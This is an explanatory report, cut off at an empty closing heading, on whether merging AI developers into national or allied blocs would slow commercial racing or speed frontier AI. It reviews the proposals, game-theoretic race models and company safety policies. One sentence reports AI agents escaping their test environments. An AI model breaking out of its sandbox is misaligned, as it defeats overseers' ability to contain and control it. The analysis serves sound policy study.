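# Whether merging AI developers into blocs slows commercial racing or speeds up frontier AI

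## What merging AI developers into blocs would involve

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. Since 2024, several writers and an official US commission have proposed replacing some or all of this competition with a single large project, run by one state or a group of allies. If the United States and China each did this, one developer led by the United States would compete with one led by China.

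Supporters expect such a merger to end the commercial race inside each group of states and leave more time for safety. Merging removes a reason to hurry by removing rivals, but it also puts their chips, staff and money under one management, which makes it easier to move fast. Whether AI development slows or speeds up depends on which effect is larger and on how the other group of states responds.

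A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Its main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A developer's research share is the fraction of its compute that it uses to make models more capable rather than to serve customers. Many of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Some also concern superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than any person.

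Commercial racing occurs when companies develop faster, or spend less on safety, than they would if rivals did not threaten their market position. A company that moves quickly because it believes speed is harmless is not racing in this sense, and losing its rivals would not slow it down. Another problem is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. A merger only partly reduces this externality, since people outside the merged organisation still bear much of the risk.

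Consolidation means bringing separate developers under one decision-maker, by merger, state control or a joint project. A bloc is a group of states that develop AI together and compete with another such group. The merged project is the single developer in a bloc after consolidation. A lead is the time by which one developer or bloc is ahead of the next. Slack is the time or resources a developer can give to safety without losing its lead. The main alternative to consolidation is a common rule, which limits the pace of development for every developer in a jurisdiction but leaves them separate.

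### Degrees of consolidation

Consolidation can go more or less far, and the intermediate forms help to tell its effects apart.

| Form | Who decides the pace | Who owns the compute | Frontier rivals left inside the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute, separate companies | Each company, within its allotted share | The contributing companies or the state | All of them |
| One licensed developer | The company's management, within the terms of its licence | The company | None |
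| National project | The government, directly or through contractors | The state, or companies under contract to it | None |
| Allied consortium | The leading state, or the members by vote | The members jointly, often with private investors | None, if all members join fully |

Companies that pool compute each keep their own decision-maker, so pooling is not consolidation in the strict sense. The Genesis Mission, a research programme of the US Department of Energy, works roughly this way for science projects. By November 2026, its 297 projects had attracted $2.5 billion in computing resources and technology from partners, and the teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The same arrangement for frontier training would give each company more compute to race with and leave the number of competitors unchanged.

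Under a single licence, the state gives one company the sole right to train frontier models. The others leave the frontier, but their chips need not pass to the licence holder. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who study the transition to advanced AI, suggest a related design in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A central project would carry out only safety tests and pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model. Several private companies would then adapt near-frontier models and sell access to them. These companies would still compete to sell AI services, but there would be no competition in pre-training, the stage that sets the pace of the frontier.

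Only the national project and the allied consortium are certain to both remove rivals and pool resources, and most published proposals are of these two types. Public ownership is different from a merger. President Trump said in June 2026 that he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). A government with stakes in several companies would gain influence over all of them, but the companies would keep competing unless it used its shares to impose a single management.

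### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide readership in June 2024 with "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave a decisive military technology to start-ups. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, rather than be literally nationalised. Their relationship with the Pentagon would be roughly like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies might join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt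 pooled their countries' nuclear work.

Aschenbrenner says openly that whoever leads the project must build AGI fast, with every chip available. His safety argument depends on that speed, because a merged project well ahead of China could use part of its lead to solve safety problems, whereas separate companies might race each other through the most dangerous period.

Official backing came later in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) places the recommendation among growing calls for the government to secure frontier research. The comparison suggests an effort to build AGI quickly, since the Manhattan Project was a crash programme to build the atomic bomb.

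Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, put security before speed in their plan. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, they concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every US frontier developer. That judgement relies heavily on unnamed sources, and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders can check little of it. If the judgement is right, faster American research helps China at least as much as the United States until the developers are secure. The Harrises therefore want the project to hinder China's progress, protect its own research, and advance capabilities only under that protection.

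They propose a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. They want private money partly because of the cost. They put the large cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $300 billion for 2025, almost a fifth of US federal discretionary spending, and expect a secure project to cost significantly more per year. Investors would earn a return on any models the project could sell securely, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

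Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts from rising costs. If a frontier computing cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars, only the richest companies and states will be able to build one. He suggests that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies build one together through a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. His closest model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of the F-35 aircraft and receive different levels of access, though he notes that the programme is notorious for overruns.

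The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow with each generation of chips. It would not ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else, so companies outside it could no longer reach the frontier. Belfield describes the result as a move "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other partners, who could object or withdraw. Belfield ranks an allied project as safer but less feasible than either a private or a purely national one.

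Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note with a draft treaty, contains the fullest set of voting rules. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Under the draft, members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) without the project's approval.

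The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all the founders together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. Half of the project's compute would be on US territory and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

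Forethought's note justifies this monopoly on the grounds that it would have room to slow down, even if only for a few months at a time, once AI systems are rapidly improving AI. But the same project would also pay for significantly larger training runs. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

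The proposals therefore differ in purpose, even though they all describe a single project. The commission's programme aims mainly to reach AGI, while the Intelsat plan aims mainly to make a pause possible. Three plans fall between these two, seeking a lead over China and justifying it partly on safety grounds. Aschenbrenner would gain the lead by building faster, Harris and Harris by stopping theft and obstructing China's projects, and Belfield by uniting the countries that make advanced chips. In all three, the merged project improves safety only if it gains the lead and later gives some of it up. The Intelsat plan depends less on getting ahead of China, which it would invite to join as a non-founding member.

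### Four positions on speed

Belfield expects consolidation to reduce racing. Markets, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly, while an allied project with a clear lead could take the time to test its systems properly. Forethought's Intelsat plan is based on a similar expectation, and adds a monopoly to make that outcome more likely.

Others expect consolidation to speed up development. Aschenbrenner favours it partly for this reason, since one programme would have the best scientists and all the available chips. A critic could agree that development would speed up and object for that reason, especially if a faster American project leads China to hurry as well.

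Bad management could cancel the gain. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris on this point, some of them government insiders, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day, because frontier AI requires committing talent and capital quickly. Belfield, who favours an allied project, concedes that it would be more bureaucratic than the market and that strict security would probably slow research and put off recruits.

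In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider it unclear which direction the overall effect would take. They weigh the end of rivalry between Western companies and the gain from pooled compute against bureaucracy, lost innovation and the possibility that China speeds up. They tentatively conclude that consolidation is harmful on balance, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

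These positions are partly compatible because they concern different factors, namely a developer's motive to hurry, its resources, and how well it uses them. A merged project could have less motive to hurry than today's companies, far more compute, and worse management. The net effect would then depend on the size of each change. The proposals cover the direction of these changes in much more depth than their size.

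### The position in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had several competing frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. China also has several, and the state can direct them closely without merging them. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, one of the best known Chinese developers, made certain employees hand in their passports, and that officials told would-be investors to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. They also describe a Chinese investment programme of one trillion yuan as a possible first step towards a nationally coordinated strategy. That is an inference about intentions, and the money could equally support several rival companies.

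The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the nearest thing to a central AI body in Washington. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumer groups and others. It does not merge developers, own their compute or set their pace.

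Ferguson's commission is investigating two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A few days before the Force began, several of the leading companies had signed a voluntary White House accord to police themselves, and they remained separate companies under it. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

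Demands for stronger measures have grown, but they differ. On 30 October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for public ownership. The companies' leaders have asked for something closer to a common rule. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal of this kind.

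This fits the doubts that Hadshar and Davidson raised in Forethought's analysis about whether a merger is inevitable, though it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, which runs to 2027 or 2028. They argue that rising training costs push towards fewer developers but not necessarily towards one, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. A government that wants AI for national security can also use defence contracts and partnerships with several companies, and antitrust law makes it harder for the companies to form a monopoly by themselves.

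## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety: the models

Nobody can observe how today's frontier developers would behave with fewer rivals, so economists and philosophers have tried to work it out with small mathematical models that change only the number of developers. These models are useful because building one requires stating exactly what a developer wants, what it can choose and what it loses in a catastrophe, and the results depend heavily on these details. The models cannot forecast the effect of a real merger.

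Solving each model means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium can be bad for everyone, because all the developers may prefer a slower race but each would lose by slowing down alone.

### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* developers to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

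A developer receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 developers do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A weak developer can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but rarely when μ is large.

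The simplest case is one in which developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

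Developers stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*. More rivals make each developer more careless because it is less likely to win, so its shortcuts are less likely to matter. Since *e* and *n* enter as a product, halving the enmity among four developers makes them as careful as two developers with the original enmity.

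The model also covers two cases in which developers have more information. If each developer knows only its own capability, strong developers take precautions and weak ones take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest developer always wins, and it gives up just enough safety to stop the second from overtaking it. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second developer. This formalizes the slack that Aschenbrenner and Belfield expect a merged project to get from a lead over China.

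The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and ability can add twice as much to the score as dropping all precautions (μ = 2).

| Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here a merger reduces the danger whatever the developers know. Knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger, but when enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each developer knows only its own.

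An extra developer can also lower the danger, but only when each developer knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the formula gives a 56 per cent chance of disaster for two developers and 72 per cent for five. With μ = 5, the chance is 3.0 per cent for two and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak developers take risks and a weak developer is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues consider such situations very specific. They call merging the most helpful way to reduce the number of developers and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, so a merger could help in both ways.

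The model offers little insight into a complete merger, however. A single developer has nobody to beat, so its payoff is *s* and it would choose complete safety, because the model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. The model also has no timeline, so it can't show whether AI arrives sooner or later. Finally, it treats a merger as removing one competitor and leaving the others as capable as before. If the two strongest developers merged, their advantage over the next would grow, and under public information they could be safer still.

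### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Safety work usually takes staff and compute as well as time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) therefore models each developer as dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the probability that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe ("conditional doom risk").

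To isolate the effect of market structure, the model keeps the industry's total resources fixed and varies the number of developers sharing them. With more developers, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and because the total is fixed, the increase comes entirely out of safety. To use invented numbers, four developers might together put seven of ten units into speed, while two might put in six. A merger moves resources from speed back to safety, so AGI arrives later and is less likely to end in catastrophe.

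This result challenges the critics' fear that pooling must speed up development. The loss of rivals slows a merged project down if it has exactly the compute that its members had before and that compute is no more productive in one place than in several. Both conditions are doubtful. Aschenbrenner's project, for example, would use public money to add compute.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also study what happens when each developer has more to spend. AGI then always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many developers there are. The effect changes sign at a critical number:

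- Below the critical number, developers expect to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger. More resources lower the conditional risk, because developers have room to pay for safety as well as speed.
- Above it, AGI has a negative expected value for the developers and they race anyway. More resources then raise the conditional risk.

It can be rational for a company to race towards something with a negative expected value "because other firms are racing," as Wioletta Dziuda put it in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so if it left, it would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from the others.

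The order of policies matters because of the critical number. Giving each company more compute would bring AGI sooner, but it would make AGI more dangerous in a crowded market and safer if a merger had first reduced the number of developers below the critical number. Dziuda similarly suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. To apply this advice, a government would need to know whether its market is above or below the critical number. That presumably depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much the companies value being first, and estimates of both differ widely.

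Besides consolidation, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed could also improve the outcome in this model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy article. It could lead private developers to behave more cautiously, even though it adds a competitor. The developers' aims matter as well as their number, so a national project run for speed would not bring the same benefit.

### What a developer demands for a month's delay

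*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures both effects in months and probabilities. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers chooses a share *x* of its compute for research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

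A lower research share delays arrival, but less than one might expect. Compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, and research compute has diminishing returns. With Gan's baseline inputs, the takeoff period *T* in months satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*),

where *x* is in per cent. A research share of 50 per cent gives 18 months, and half that share gives 22.1 months.

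Danger comes both from using capable models and from training more capable ones. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces both dangers. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. But a slower developer also spends more months with dangerous models in use, so delay is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge reduces danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

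Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay reduces *H*. At a research share of 50 per cent, an extra month of knowledge removes 10.8 per cent and an extra month of exposure adds back 2.6 per cent, which leaves about 8.3 per cent after rounding. These percentages are hundredths of a unit of *H*, not percentage points of probability. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, reducing *H* by 0.083 lowers that chance by roughly two percentage points.

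A developer's payoff is the probability that the industry survives, multiplied by the discounted value of what the developer then has. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, each keeps a company worth *B*, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^κ. At Gan's value of κ, 0.075, a year's head start multiplies those odds by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would have a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

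Gan uses these pieces to derive what he calls a developer's hurdle, the reduction in hazard it demands before it accepts one more month of delay. The derivation starts with *N* developers moving at the same pace, one of which considers arriving a month earlier.

1. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its payoff sooner. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year.
2. It also gains better odds. Its chance of winning rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a proportion of everything the developer expects to receive, this is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
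3. Its speed adds danger, but each developer accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the month it saves adds only *V*/*N*.
4. In equilibrium the cost equals the gain, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The industry also counts the whole hazard rather than a fraction of it, so the hurdle is only *r*. The hurdle is higher when developers race. The hazard externality adds (*N* − 1)*r*, and the contest for the prize adds κ(*N* − 1)π. This second term is the effect of commercial racing.

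For three developers, Gan sets π at 0.5, which makes the prize worth three times as much as one company. The hurdle is then 8.3 per cent a month, made up of 0.25 points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. With two developers, the prize makes up 60 per cent of the industry's value, but there is only one rival to take it from, so the hurdle is 5.0 per cent, of which the contest accounts for 4.5 points. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 per cent, of which the contest accounts for 9.6 points. The table shows what these hurdles imply.

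| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 |
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lengthens the takeoff period by almost ten months and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Removing the last rival lowers that probability by another 47 points, to 6 per cent, and lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months. With *N* = 1, the contest term disappears and the hurdle falls to *r*, as it does under a common rule. The single-developer figures assume the compute of one company, because the model removes a rival's chips along with the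 rival. A merged project that kept the chips could move faster.

The 69 months also require great patience, because a research share of 0.06 per cent is almost a complete halt. If a common rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, Gan calculates that the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the takeoff period lasts 30 months. The probability of catastrophe is then 47 per cent, only six percentage points lower than in a race between two developers. A single developer that could delay by no more than a year would be in a similar position, so most of the benefit of a full merger in this model comes from being willing to wait for years.

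### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and they are not estimates of any real developer's behaviour. The 18-month takeoff period, the 75 per cent catastrophe probability and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research and chooses κ to make that the equilibrium. This choice is largely why the contest makes up 94 per cent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle. The calculation shows only that if developers face this much danger and still devote half their compute to research, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain it, since together they supply only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent.

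The added risk is also hard to divide between the contest and the hazard externality, because the split depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest alone cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved by a common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The two forces reinforce each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, were three times as large.

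The case for a merger depends more on the assumed level of danger. Gan repeats the calculation with a catastrophe probability of 25 per cent at full speed, keeping three developers and a 50 per cent research share.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Reduction from ending the race | 69 points | 21 points |
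| Racing hurdle, % a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Contest's share of the reduction, averaged over both orders of removal | 65% | 44% |

At a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, developers still race faster than they would under a common rule, but much less is at stake, and the hazard externality explains more than half of the difference on average. Below about 12 per cent, the contest isn't needed to explain a research share of 50 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers beyond that share. Surveys of AI researchers give median catastrophe probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general estimates because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. Even so, a reader who finds 75 per cent far too high should also expect a much smaller benefit from consolidation.

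The reward for being early, κ, matters about as much as the number of rivals. If κ is half as large, three developers take 29.4 months and run a 49 per cent risk, which is slightly better than removing one of them. If κ is twice as large, they race as fast as four developers would. Forcing all three to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety lowers the risk to 54 per cent, about the same as merging the three into two. The requirement doesn't lower the risk further because the developers respond by putting the other 75 per cent into research.

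Another assumption favours partial mergers. In the baseline, total hazard at a given research share is the same however many developers there are, so each of two developers creates half of it and takes that half into account. Gan also considers a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The formula for that version gives a hurdle of about 7.5 per cent for two developers, barely below the 8.3 per cent for three. The developers left after a merger would then slow down much less than in the baseline, although total risk still falls in Gan's calculations because there are fewer sources of hazard.

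### Fewer rivals and no rivals

Gan's results suggest that the last rival matters most. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two developers can be the worst number. Each developer in this model decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone. Everyone's risk depends on the least careful developer, so a more careful one becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restraint, and the one that values winning most determines which levels are possible.

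Polborn's formula can be applied to a contest that strongly favours the most powerful technology, with a prize worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is 42 per cent with two developers, 39 per cent with three and 32 per cent with five. When a developer has more rivals, making its technology slightly stronger is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. A merger that reduced three developers to two would therefore slightly raise the risk. A single developer would choose a safe level of technology because it would have no rivals to beat.

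The result holds only if no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe. If one does, three developers can be worse than two. Restraint also uses no resources directly in this model, whereas safety does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (including Polborn). This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. The safest reading is that a merger leaving two developers has an uncertain effect, and that the models more clearly support a merger that removes the last rival.

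Even then the gain may be small. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop at a constant speed until they stop for good. The risk of disaster grows as the technology advances and ends once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither stops before the point where a monopolist would, or goes beyond the point where a company would stop if it believed its rival was standing still. These two points are the same when a rival's progress does not change the proportional gain from developing further, so removing the rival then makes no difference. But if the companies learn of each other's stops very slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. In this model, the value of a merger therefore depends on how well rivals can observe each other.

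Competition can delay the release of AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing companies with a pair that maximises joint profit, as merged companies would. Each can release its system immediately or test it first. When being first brings a large market share, competitors may release too early. But if their systems have similar flaws and testing reveals little, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its mistakes. In some of these cases, a merged company would release both systems immediately, because it would benefit from what it learned from each. The model covers only the release of finished systems, so it does not imply that merged developers would train new ones faster.

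Choi and colleagues also show why a monopolist can still choose the wrong time. Its interests match society's only if the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to its liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out harm to anyone else, so the 6 per cent risk is the amount that would suit the developers.

### What the models omit

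Developers in the three main models choose once and cannot react to what their rivals do later. Real companies watch each other, which can partly replace a merger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company moves ahead of that knowledge.

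If the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels they may either race or restrain their pace, and at high levels a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because each company would rather hold back than risk losing everything. Models in which companies make a single, final choice may therefore exaggerate the need to remove rivals when the danger is large and visible. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their most capable AI systems for some time before releasing them, as frontier developers often do.

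A more serious gap for judging the proposals is that none of these models covers a merged project that takes over its former rivals' chips and then receives public money for more. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a merger makes nobody more capable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let fewer developers share the same pool of compute, and they examine larger budgets separately, but their result on fragmentation assumes a fixed total. In Gan's model, each developer has its own compute, and the number of developers changes without any transfer between them.

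None of the three includes a foreign competitor alongside a domestic merger either, and Gan explicitly excludes foreign rivals. The most favourable results all depend on having no rival left, but a merged American project would still face China, so the contest term in its hurdle would not fall to zero. The size of that term would depend on how far ahead the project was and how much both governments valued being first. The prize would also be different, since a state that fears military defeat may accept more danger than a company that fears losing customers. A model of the actual proposals would need to include both this foreign contest and the pooled compute, which together could offset much of the slowing from removing domestic rivals.

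## What companies have done under competitive pressure

In all these models, developers hurry because they have rivals. A merger can end commercial racing only if today's companies hurry for that reason too. Their safety policies, the size of their leads and their behaviour after serious accidents in 2026 give some indirect evidence about whether they do.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

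Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, dates from September 2023. It originally required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

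Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

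Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping its position. The change shows what Anthropic expects from competition, but is weaker evidence of what competition has already done. Anthropic also had other reasons for the change. It had found fixed lists of safety controls too rigid, and its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) presented the new version as a response to shortcomings found over more than two years. A company that wants more freedom also has an incentive to blame its competitors.

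Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
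| All competitors at this level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race against careless competitors, where the models generally predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. The situation in the first row is closest to that of a merged project far ahead of the other bloc. Anthropic would use such a lead for safety, but only while it lasted.

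In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

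A merger of the American developers would leave no domestic rival to trigger this clause, but a careless release by a Chinese developer still could. The clause may also change, because OpenAI decided in August 2026 to revise its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability and records which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

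However, the lead often passed between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. The release dates and scores in Epoch's data imply that OpenAI led from June 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch counts every change at the top, even when the difference in scores is within the margin of error.

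The time a competitor needs to catch up is a better measure of a company's lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after 47 days, and it scored 161.0, practically the same given the uncertainty in both scores. By this measure, OpenAI was nearly seven weeks ahead of Anthropic. The true lead could be longer or shorter, since companies can hold back finished models.

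A seven-week gap leaves a company little slack, and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict few precautions when companies are this close. But close scores don't show why the companies move fast. Two companies could also be seven weeks apart if they hurried only because they expected great benefits from AI.

### Why companies say they cannot slow alone

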